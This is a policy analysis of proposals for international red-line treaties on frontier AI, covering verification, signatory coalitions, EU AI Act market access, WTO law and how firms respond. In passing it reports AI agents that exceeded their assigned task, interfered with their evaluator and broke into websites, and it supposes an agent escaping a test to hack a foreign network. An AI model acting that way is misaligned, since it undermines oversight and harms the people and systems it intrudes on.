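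They also expect that democracies would keep their promises under a treaty, while authoritarian governments would either cheat or refuse to sign, and then use American restraint to catch up with or overtake the United States. McBride and Thierer point out that China declined to support even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. They add that Russia and China have used cooperation on internet rules to promote more authoritarian norms, and could do the same with AI.

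Their third argument is that compliance would be hard to verify. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had a clear goal and could watch for scarce, bulky materials. With AI, people disagree even within one country about what a safe or "aligned" model is. Checking a model might also require deep access to its code and data, and the first AI safety institutes struggled to get early access even from companies. McBride and Thierer think rival states are very unlikely to grant deep access.

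The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that the fear of cheating is reasonable. But the treaty that Moscow broke had no inspectors, so it is better evidence against unverified promises than against treaties in general. The argument against American restraint is strongest if China doesn't restrain itself. If both countries halted and could check on each other, the United States would give up future gains, but China could not use the halt to overtake it. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

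Their draft avoids the dispute over what "safe" means, because inspectors would count chips and operations instead of judging a model's values, but access would still be a problem. American developers would have to show Chinese inspectors their code and data for every run above 10²² operations, and vice versa. The draft would give inspectors only supervised access, on site or through an approved secure channel, and forbid them to remove data from the facility. The ban on larger runs would also keep the newest frontier models out of the process, but good training methods are valuable secrets even for smaller runs.

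Some people want to race to build superintelligence because they expect it to bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this belief is also a reason not to race. If states care most about survival and the winner could overpower everyone, a race makes war between great powers more likely. It also raises the risks of losing control of the superintelligence and undermining liberal democracy. This argument is strong against anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but much weaker against McBride and Thierer, whose case rests on ordinary economic and military advantages and doesn't depend on superintelligence.

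Their article was published in January 2025, and incidents since then have made some of the risks look less hypothetical. Wagman cites OpenAI agents that went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, and neither proves that a treaty would have prevented it, but both weaken the claim that governments have little to negotiate about.

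### The facts in dispute

| Question | United States and China first | Middle powers first | No binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the greatest danger? | A superintelligence that nobody controls | Loss of control, domination by one state, or war | A world in which China sets the direction of AI |
| Can rivals check each other? | Yes, mainly by tracking chips | Yes, once they accept inspections | Only with access that they will refuse |
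| Can smaller states move a superpower? | They can help, but the two leaders are essential | Yes, if they act early and together | Their efforts would mostly weaken the United States |
| What happens if nobody signs? | Someone builds superintelligence too soon | The leader's advantage grows until it is permanent | The United States probably stays ahead |

Governments could test the claims about verification without agreeing to a halt. American and Chinese inspectors could try to confirm what the chips in one data centre in each country are doing, and see how many secrets they learn in the process. If they could tell a banned training run from ordinary use without learning much else, McBride and Thierer's objection about access would be much weaker. If they could not, the MIRI draft and the middle-power proposal would both have a serious problem, because both rely on this kind of check.

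The leverage of middle powers is harder to test in advance. Counting who supplies which parts would show how much damage an embargo could do, but not how much damage a superpower would accept. That depends on how close its leaders think they are to superintelligence, which they may not reveal.

The camps disagree most about how large the danger is, and experts have not settled the question. Scher and colleagues note that many put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower could accept every claim in their draft about chips and inspections and still prefer to keep the American lead. Even people who accept the 10% estimate could reject the draft if they expected China to cheat undetected, because the most dangerous project would then continue despite American restraint.

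## Which states are ready to sign, and what weight would they carry?

No red-line treaty was open for signature in December 2026, so the best evidence of which states would join one is what governments have endorsed, refused and negotiated on related subjects. The most willing states are mostly middle powers. They are still too few to bring the middle-power agreement into force, and they have not promised to penalise anyone.

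### The September declaration

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026 with the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The text that the President of Finland published asks UN members to explore creating an international institution. It also asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise.

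None of these requests is a red line, because the signatories did not name anything that a developer must never build or a government must never do. They came closest when they wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but a treaty would have to turn that principle into specific prohibitions.

Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The 20 do not include the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil, South Korea, the United Kingdom or France. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

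France did not endorse the September text but organised the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, so a state's absence from a list of signatories does not always mean it refused. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names six of the states that signed the Paris Declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The other five had already endorsed the September text, so the Paris Declaration widened the group only slightly. The leaders of Japan and the United Kingdom and the US Treasury secretary took part in the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). But the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

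Governments have agreed more readily to texts that require less of them, as Barrett's model predicts. China, India, Japan and Brazil all signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). That statement did not call for mandatory testing of frontier models.

### How large is the group?

The middle-power agreement would need members that together account for 20% of both world output and world population. The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2025 that world output that year was about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, and the World Bank counted about 8.14 billion people in 2024. Members would therefore need a combined output of about $23.4 trillion and a population of about 1.63 billion.

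The first 20 countries produce about $18.1 trillion and have about 490 million people, so they fail both tests. If the Commission president's signature counts for the whole EU, the group passes the output test but still fails the population test. Its output rises to $29.4 trillion, because all 27 EU members produce $21.1 trillion, compared with $9.8 trillion for the eight on the list. Its population rises to about 770 million, less than half of what it needs.

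| Group | Output, 20 countries only | Population, 20 countries only | Output, with the whole EU | Population, with the whole EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15% | 6% | 25% | 9% |
| Plus India | 19% | 24% | 29% | 27% |
| Plus Japan | 19% | 8% | 29% | 11% |
| Plus Brazil | 17% | 9% | 27% | 12% |
| Plus all three | 25% | 28% | 34% | 31% |

India matters most because it has nearly 18% of the world's people. With the whole EU and India, the group would pass both tests. With only the 20 countries and India, it would pass the population test but fall about $1.2 trillion short on output, which either Japan or Brazil could make up. Without India, the group would be 860 million people short even with the whole EU, so neither Japan nor Brazil would help much. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil could make up that shortfall, but only if all four joined.

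The drafters would have to say how they measure output. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, India accounts for more than 8% of world output instead of 3.5%. The 20 countries and India would then narrowly pass both tests without the rest of the EU.

They would also have to say how to count the EU. It can make treaties in areas where it has powers, such as rules for products sold in its single market, but its member states are responsible for their own national security. A ban on releasing certain models might therefore bind all 27 members through the EU, while a ban on military uses would need each government's agreement. Ursula von der Leyen's signature does not mean that France, Italy or Poland would agree to a military ban.

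Passing the tests would not guarantee a state much leverage. Kenya would bring three times as many people into the agreement as the Netherlands, but it has no comparable control over the supply of AI chips. Some signatories also have commitments to the United States that could conflict with the agreement. Australia and Singapore, for example, belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains.

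### What have the signatories promised?

The percentages above show how large a coalition these countries could form, but not how likely they are to form it. A prime minister can endorse a declaration in a day and give up almost nothing by doing so. Endorsement doesn't commit a country to ratify a treaty, let alone to impose penalties on the United States or China.

Officials often explicitly rule out any legal commitment. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to share methods for testing AI and work on making international rules more compatible. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". Norway had launched the September declaration, but agreed only to a statement of intent even with a close ally.

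The European Commission has also given mixed signals. Its president joined the call to explore a new international institution, but in October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The two positions are compatible, since a law can be sufficient within Europe without applying to laboratories elsewhere. But a Commission satisfied with its own law has less reason to risk a trade dispute for a treaty.

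The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows how slowly signatures can turn into binding commitments. It needs only five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the day it opened in September 2024. A year later, no signatory had ratified it. The signatories included Norway and Iceland, which both later endorsed the September declaration.

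That convention is also less demanding than a red-line treaty would be. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. For private companies, they can either apply the convention's principles directly or take other measures. If governments take this long over a text that leaves them so much freedom, they are unlikely to ratify a ban on self-improving systems quickly unless something frightens them.

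Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which are on the September list, are among the countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty. Their withdrawal suggests that they would want to know what Russia was doing before they gave up a military use of AI, though it doesn't make their concern about AI insincere.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed to?

Trump's adviser Kratsios made clear at the Security Council that the American government opposes the kind of institution the September signatories want to explore. In 2025, Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* had already described the United States as having rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies.

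At home, the administration has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Report notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. It would also not be illegal for a company to break its promise. Outside auditors could eventually produce evidence useful to a treaty body, but the accord gives other governments no right to see it.

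Trump has been more willing to talk to China than to join a multilateral body. The White House said the two presidents' new U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue would continue by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this as a reference to their meeting in Shenzhen. The White House gave no starting date for the channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

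An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, American officials could explain what had happened before China responded. But the channel would only limit the damage after a red line was crossed. It would not forbid crossing the line or require either country to restrict the development of such agents.

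CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His estimate is well above Epoch AI's average of seven months, and the larger the lead, the more the United States would seem to give up by halting. His remark about openness is an even greater obstacle to the MIRI draft, which would have Chinese inspectors examine training runs in the United States.

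By the American account, the US and Chinese leaders came closer to a red line when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he also said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This would go further than the two countries' 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

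The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The article does not mention a limit on military use. Bessent's version also leaves open what counts as a major action, and whether a human who approves a long list of targets at once is "involved". A treaty would have to settle both questions, and each government would need the answers to judge whether the other had kept its commitment.

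Each government was also protecting its position. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted there, said Xi had achieved his aim, which was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They may well make their understanding on military AI more precise there, but neither has proposed a halt to frontier development.

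China says it wants a multilateral body of its own design. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. Dawn reports that Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders the organization could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". He emphasised cooperation and shared benefits more than prohibitions.

That offer could appeal to the large developing countries that a middle-power coalition would need to pass its population test. The September signatories seem aware of the problem, since they promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI between countries. A government could join both bodies, but it might hesitate to penalise China if it relied on the Shanghai organisation for models or training.

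### Autonomous weapons as a test of consensus

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the United States opposed a move towards binding rules on autonomous weapons at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. The conference works by consensus. The American position is consistent with Bessent's account, because a government can favour human control and still refuse a legal duty to maintain it. The same distinction would matter in talks on almost any other red line.

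The conference started from a better position than talks on frontier AI would. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

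Russia also objected to the conference's rules, which forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week, diplomats told reporters, and negotiators finished only after 4 a.m. on the Saturday (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)). Under the resulting two-year mandate, the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open" (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). But the same consensus rule will apply to the result, so the three opponents can block a binding protocol in 2028 as well.

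Consensus has kept Russia, Israel and the United States in the talks, and each has accepted that an instrument of some kind should exist. But it also meant that supporters of a treaty could not begin formal negotiations on one.

Voting figures can exaggerate support for a binding agreement. In October, 163 states backed the General Assembly committee's resolution, but only about 100 pressed for binding rules soon. Some of the others may not have objected to binding rules but had other priorities. Even so, a prediction of a treaty's membership based on the October vote could be wrong by dozens of states.

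Support for one red line is also a weak predictor of support for another. Of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in Geneva, only Ireland was among the first to endorse the September declaration on frontier AI. Brazil would add 212 million people to a coalition, but its diplomats have campaigned more visibly on weapons than on frontier models. A treaty covering both subjects might attract both groups of countries, but it might also give each group a reason to object.

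Supporters of binding weapons rules can still leave the consensus forum. Some observers and former military officials say states should be ready to consider a separate process, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The Mine Ban Treaty is one precedent. Another is the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which came from talks that the General Assembly set up. A two-thirds majority of all 193 UN members is 129 states, so the 163 that voted in October would be more than enough to start such talks if most of them kept their position.

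A treaty negotiated that way could ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot control, and it could take effect without the United States, Russia or Israel. It would protect people from the forces of the states that joined and might make such weapons less acceptable elsewhere. But most states bordering Russia would probably stay out, as several now stay out of the landmine treaty. Supporters also have to decide when to leave the current talks. If they leave before 2028, the three opponents can blame them for walking out, and if they wait, armies will have two more years to buy the weapons and build their plans around them.

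## How can market access reach firms whose state has not signed?

A government that refuses to join a red-line treaty is not legally bound by it, but its companies still want customers abroad. Other governments can set conditions on those companies' market access in two ways. They can set requirements for the products a firm sells, wherever the firm is based, or they can exclude every firm based in a state that does not regulate AI well enough, including careful firms.

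### A rule on products: the EU's AI Act

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider has no office there. It also applies to foreign providers and users of an AI system if someone uses the system's output in the EU. Suppose a recruitment agency in Bangalore runs an AI system on its own computers there to rank applicants for a job in Lyon. The Act applies because the employer uses the ranking in France.

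Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their profile alone. These bans have applied since February 2025. A firm that breaks one faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion, even if most of its turnover came from outside Europe.

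The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The wording is a useful model for limiting behaviour without outlawing a capability. A developer may build a system that is technically able to make such images, but may not put it on the market if making them is its purpose, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes.

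A developer can meet that standard without proving that its system will never misbehave. Many developers of large language models probably could not prove that. But a safeguard that is reasonable for sexual images may be far too weak for biological weapons, where a single failure could cause irreversible harm.

The Act mostly bans practices that a state can keep out of its own territory. It allows models that could help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control, but requires their developers to manage the risks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and follow a copyright policy. Except for some open-weight developers, they must also document how they trained and tested the model and inform companies that build on it.

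Developers of the most capable models must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft and test them, including by attacking their safeguards. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself, through the developer's servers or with access to the code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can in effect switch off a model in Europe if the model runs on the developer's servers, but not an open-weight model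 that people have already downloaded.

Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same model to an army and to the public, the Act still covers the public version. Similar exclusions recur in the laws that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveys, and governments often don't publish their separate rules for defence. These market rules therefore do not protect against autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command.

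### A rule on countries: certifying the home state

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of firms. The system would work as follows:

1. A group of states agrees on minimum standards for overseeing AI developers.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. For example, it might license training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
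3. The organisation checks that the state has adopted the rules and is able to enforce them.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified state went into making them.
5. They can also stop exporting chips and other inputs to uncertified states.

Making a safer product would not exempt a developer in an uncertified state from the ban. The developer would have to relocate or persuade its government to change the law, as American chemical companies did when the Chemical Weapons Convention threatened their exports.

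The organisation could also refuse to certify any state that did not impose the trade bans itself. A member that stopped punishing outsiders would then lose its own certification and its access to the other markets. This gives each member a reason to enforce the bans, whereas in most agreements each would rather let others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues concede that the rule makes the agreement harder to launch, and that if a few large markets left, others could follow in a chain.

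Certification might be easier for the United States and China to accept than the mutual inspections in the MIRI draft. National regulators would examine their own companies, and the international organisation would assess the regulators. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but the organisation would learn much less if a regulator covered up for a company its government favours. Smaller states could ask the organisation to monitor their firms directly, which would cost them less than building their own agency and give outsiders more confidence in the result.

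The import ban is the least practical part. AI from an uncertified state could have helped design a car, write its software or plan its delivery, and a customs officer could not tell by inspecting the car. If the United States were uncertified, members might have to refuse many of each other's products too, because their own companies use American models. The ban would probably have to start with something narrower, such as AI services and products that contain a model.

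Certification could begin without every major power. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with "just a few major players" and using trade to attract the rest. Their proposal excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

In their 2024 Beijing statement, the IDAIS scientists also called on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. They expected their market-access condition, based on an audit of each country's rules, to succeed in "effectively preventing development and deployment" of systems that cross red lines. That is too optimistic if a government values such a system more than its exports. Domestic rules would do most to prevent development, and trade could only give a government a reason to adopt them.

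### Pooling the markets of middle powers

In June 2026, BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quoted an unnamed policy adviser who thought that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser proposed a coalition of middle powers. A developer has little to lose in a single market of Canada's size and can threaten to leave it.

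Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr made a similar case in a Project Syndicate commentary in October. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members to open their combined markets only to companies that meet common safety requirements. These would include mandatory testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, and agree on red lines in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

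Together, those countries and the whole EU produce about $34 trillion a year, or 29% of world output, based on the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025. Suppose meeting their requirements would cost a developer 5% of its sales. It might abandon Brazil if Brazil accounted for 2% of its sales, but it would have a strong reason to comply if the whole group accounted for 25%. Common requirements would also be cheaper to meet than six different sets, provided each country accepted tests carried out in the others.

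This plan puts the condition on companies, so an American developer could comply without any change in American law. That makes it easier to start than certification, but it gives the American government less reason to sign a treaty. The coalition also has to prevent its members from undercutting each other. If South Korea quietly accepted a weaker audit to attract investment, companies would have their models audited there and sell them throughout the group.

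Trade agreements could help hold the members together, because a country that broke the AI rules might also lose trade benefits. Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article from Australia's Lowy Institute, cites the digital agreement between Singapore and Australia, which treats AI as an area for cooperation and has binding rules on data flows. The two countries could extend those rules to AI safety. Southeast Asian states are also preparing a digital agreement with provisions on AI. Such agreements bind only the countries that sign them, so they could strengthen the coalition but could not oblige an outsider to accept its rules.

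### Precedents in shipping and finance

Shipping is the closest precedent for a rule on products. A ship normally has to follow the treaties its flag state has joined, so an owner could avoid safety rules by registering it in a state that had joined none. The main treaties on safety and pollution prevent this by requiring parties to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own ships. Inspectors in a party's port apply the treaty's standards to these ships and can detain them until the owner repairs serious defects. European ports can also ban ships after repeated detentions.

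The flag state does not have to consent, because the port belongs to another country and the shipowner chooses to enter it. Under the rule, shipowners gain little by registering with a state outside the treaty. Parties to the main safety treaty now register about 99% of the world's merchant tonnage, although many states had other reasons to join. Warships are exempt from the treaty, much as military systems are exempt from the AI Act. Some tankers that carry sanctioned oil also escape the rule by avoiding strict ports.

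Aviation already has rules that depend on how well a foreign government regulates. As Trager and colleagues describe, the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other governments oversee their airlines according to international standards. If a government fails, the agency can bar that country's airlines, even those that are safe. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet the same international minimum. The United States and China therefore both accept judging foreign regulators in principle, at least when the standards suit them.

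The Financial Action Task Force assesses how well countries prevent money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, suggests the task force as a model for monitoring whether countries keep to AI standards. The task force's assessors examine a country's laws and then judge how well they work in practice against 11 expected outcomes. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a grey list for closer monitoring, and the worst cases go on a black list. The task force has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but banks elsewhere respond to a listing by checking transactions with that country more closely or refusing them.

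Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the task force's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The increase shows that many governments changed their laws, but not that criminals laundered less money, which is very hard to measure.

The task force has put much less pressure on powerful countries. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, but the task force did not put the country on either list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist the country. An AI organisation would have even more difficulty, because its members would depend on technology from the states it most needed to judge.

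### What trade law allows

Most major economies belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit how members restrict each other's sales. No WTO agreement deals specifically with AI. Judges would probably treat an AI chip or a robot as a good and a chatbot on a foreign server as a service, and somewhat different rules apply to each.

WTO members must generally treat similar products from all other members alike. A safety test that every model must pass, including domestic ones, may satisfy this rule. A ban on products from uncertified states breaks the rule, so a government imposing the ban would need an exception.

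The general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, or public morals. Judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on agreed AI standards would probably pass if they were effective. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly important enough, but a government would also have to show that keeping a product out of its market helped to prevent one. That is much easier to show for a chatbot that gives advice on weapons than for a car designed with an uncertified model.

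Even a necessary measure fails if a government applies it in an arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory way. Two disputes that the United States partly lost illustrate this.

The first dispute concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of protecting turtles, even though the boats were fishing abroad. But it faulted the United States for requiring other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, refusing turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries, and negotiating seriously with some exporters but not others.

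The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that worked about as well, admit individual shipments from boats that used the devices, and make a serious effort to negotiate. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised rules. The ruling is encouraging for AI red lines because a government may be able to set conditions on how a foreign company makes a product, as well as on the product itself.

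In the other case, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online gambling from abroad. The Appellate Body found in 2005 that a government could ban an online service completely to protect public morals. But a law on horse racing appeared to let American companies take some bets online, so the United States had not shown that its ban treated foreign companies equally. A coalition that banned foreign self-improving systems would have the same problem if it let its own laboratories build them.

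| Legal question | Rule on products | Rule on countries |
|---|---|---|
| Does it treat trading partners alike? | Yes, if every model has to pass the same test | No, so it needs an exception |
| Is there an obvious milder measure? | Sometimes, such as restricting who may use the product | Yes, testing each firm's product |
| Can a careful firm from a hold-out sell? | Yes, once it passes | Only if firms can qualify individually |
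| What would help most in a dispute? | Equal limits on domestic firms | Genuine negotiations and acceptance of different national rules |

A market-access rule that applies to whole countries would be legally safer if it let firms qualify individually, as the revised shrimp rules did. But this exemption would weaken the rule, because if OpenAI could qualify without any change in American law, it would have little reason to lobby Washington to join the treaty. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by exempting only states that complied with its limits.

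Governments could instead rely on the security exceptions, which allow a member to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only for nuclear materials, supplies for armed forces, and action during war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, judges in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that they could check whether such an emergency existed. A general fear of future AI systems might not qualify. A separate exception covers measures that carry out Security Council decisions, but the United States and China can each veto those decisions.

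Trager and colleagues also hope that the new organisation's standards would help in disputes over goods, because WTO rules favour measures based on international standards. An organisation with closed membership might not get this benefit. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because the body that set it was not open to all WTO members. Founders of an AI coalition therefore have a legal reason to let any state join, even one they expect to decline.

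The threat of a WTO ruling is weaker than it used to be. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing, unless both sides have agreed to arbitration. The EU, China and Japan have joined an arbitration arrangement, but the United States has not. A dispute between the EU and the United States might therefore depend less on the law than on the tariffs each side was willing to impose.

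### Training that never leads to a sale

A company can cross some red lines without selling anything. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. It covers a company's own use of an AI system only if that use is in the Union. A developer in California could therefore train a self-improving system and use it for research in its own laboratory, and the Act would not apply unless the system or its output reached Europe. The developer could still sell Europeans a weaker model that passed every test.

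Some developers may have nothing to sell until it is too late. Safe Superintelligence, an American company, announced at its founding in 2024 that superintelligence would be its first product. Until then, it would have no sales for other countries to threaten to block.

A government can influence more of what foreign developers do if it makes sales depend on evidence of their conduct abroad. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), the university's head, Tshilidzi Marwala, proposes "governance passports", records that auditors could use to check how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model. A port inspector can see whether a ship's hull meets the rules, but nobody can reliably reconstruct a model's whole training history from the finished product, so a passport would be only as trustworthy as the records behind it.

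| Condition for selling | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The product passes safety tests | Dangerous behaviour that the tests reveal | How the developer built the product |
| The developer supplies records of the product's training | The history of that product | Models that the developer keeps for itself |
| Auditors can check all the developer's large training runs and internal uses | Unreleased models too | Developers that sell nothing in the territory |
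| The home state licenses all large civilian training runs | Developers with no foreign sales too | The state's own military and intelligence projects |

An audit of the whole company would cover the self-improving system in California. It would also have to include sister companies, since a developer could otherwise train models in one company and sell them through another. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act already groups related companies to determine which authority supervises a system.

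If market access depended on inspections, a foreign company would have to reveal its most valuable secrets to sell in one market. Its government might forbid this, especially if the company also worked for the armed forces. Placing the condition on the home state avoids that confrontation by leaving the inspections to the state's own regulator, but it depends on the government agreeing to regulate. If that government took over the most dangerous project and ran it as a military programme, the project would no longer have sales to lose.

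## Do firms comply, adapt or leave, and how do their governments respond?

A foreign company that faces a market-access condition can change its product everywhere, build a separate version for the regulated market, or leave that market. It can also break the rule and hope to avoid a penalty, or ask its own government to get the rule changed. People outside the regulated market benefit only if the company changes its product everywhere.

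### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) describes how EU rules spread to other countries without a treaty. Companies adopt the rules worldwide because making one version of a product costs less than making several. Bradford gives five conditions for this. The market must be large enough that companies don't want to lose it. Its regulators need the skill and powers to enforce their rules, and its politicians must want strict ones. The rules must also cover something that cannot easily move to a laxer country, such as consumers rather than investors' money. Lastly, making different versions for different markets must be impractical or too expensive.

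AI meets these conditions only in part. The EU accounts for about 18% of world output, and few people will move abroad to get access to better AI. But a company can train its models almost anywhere, so EU rules are more likely to change the products companies sell than the models they build.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, used a draft of the AI Act to assess whether companies would follow the Act outside Europe and whether other governments would copy it. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the Act. They thought the companies most likely to follow it outside Europe were large American firms selling systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.

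A company's response depends largely on how late in development it can make separate versions of its product for different markets. Just before release, it can add a notice, only in Europe, telling users they are talking to a machine. To change what a model learns in training for Europe alone, it might have to train two models.

### A firm's choice in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm would earn 25 from the regulated market before the cost of complying. Complying worldwide costs 15, including sales lost elsewhere to less restricted products, and making a separate version for the regulated market costs 8. The firm compares what it would have left in each case.

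| Situation | Comply worldwide | Make a separate version | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm can easily change the product for one region | 25 − 15 = 10 | 25 − 8 = 17 | 0 | Separate version |
| Training fixes the prohibited trait, so a separate version costs 40 | 25 − 15 = 10 | 25 − 40 = −15 | 0 | Comply worldwide |
| Worldwide compliance also rises to 30 | 25 − 30 = −5 | 25 − 40 = −15 | 0 | Leave |

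If more countries adopted the rule and the regulated market came to yield 50, the firm would stay even in the last situation, because complying worldwide would leave it 20. In the first situation, it would still split its product, because a separate version would still be cheaper.

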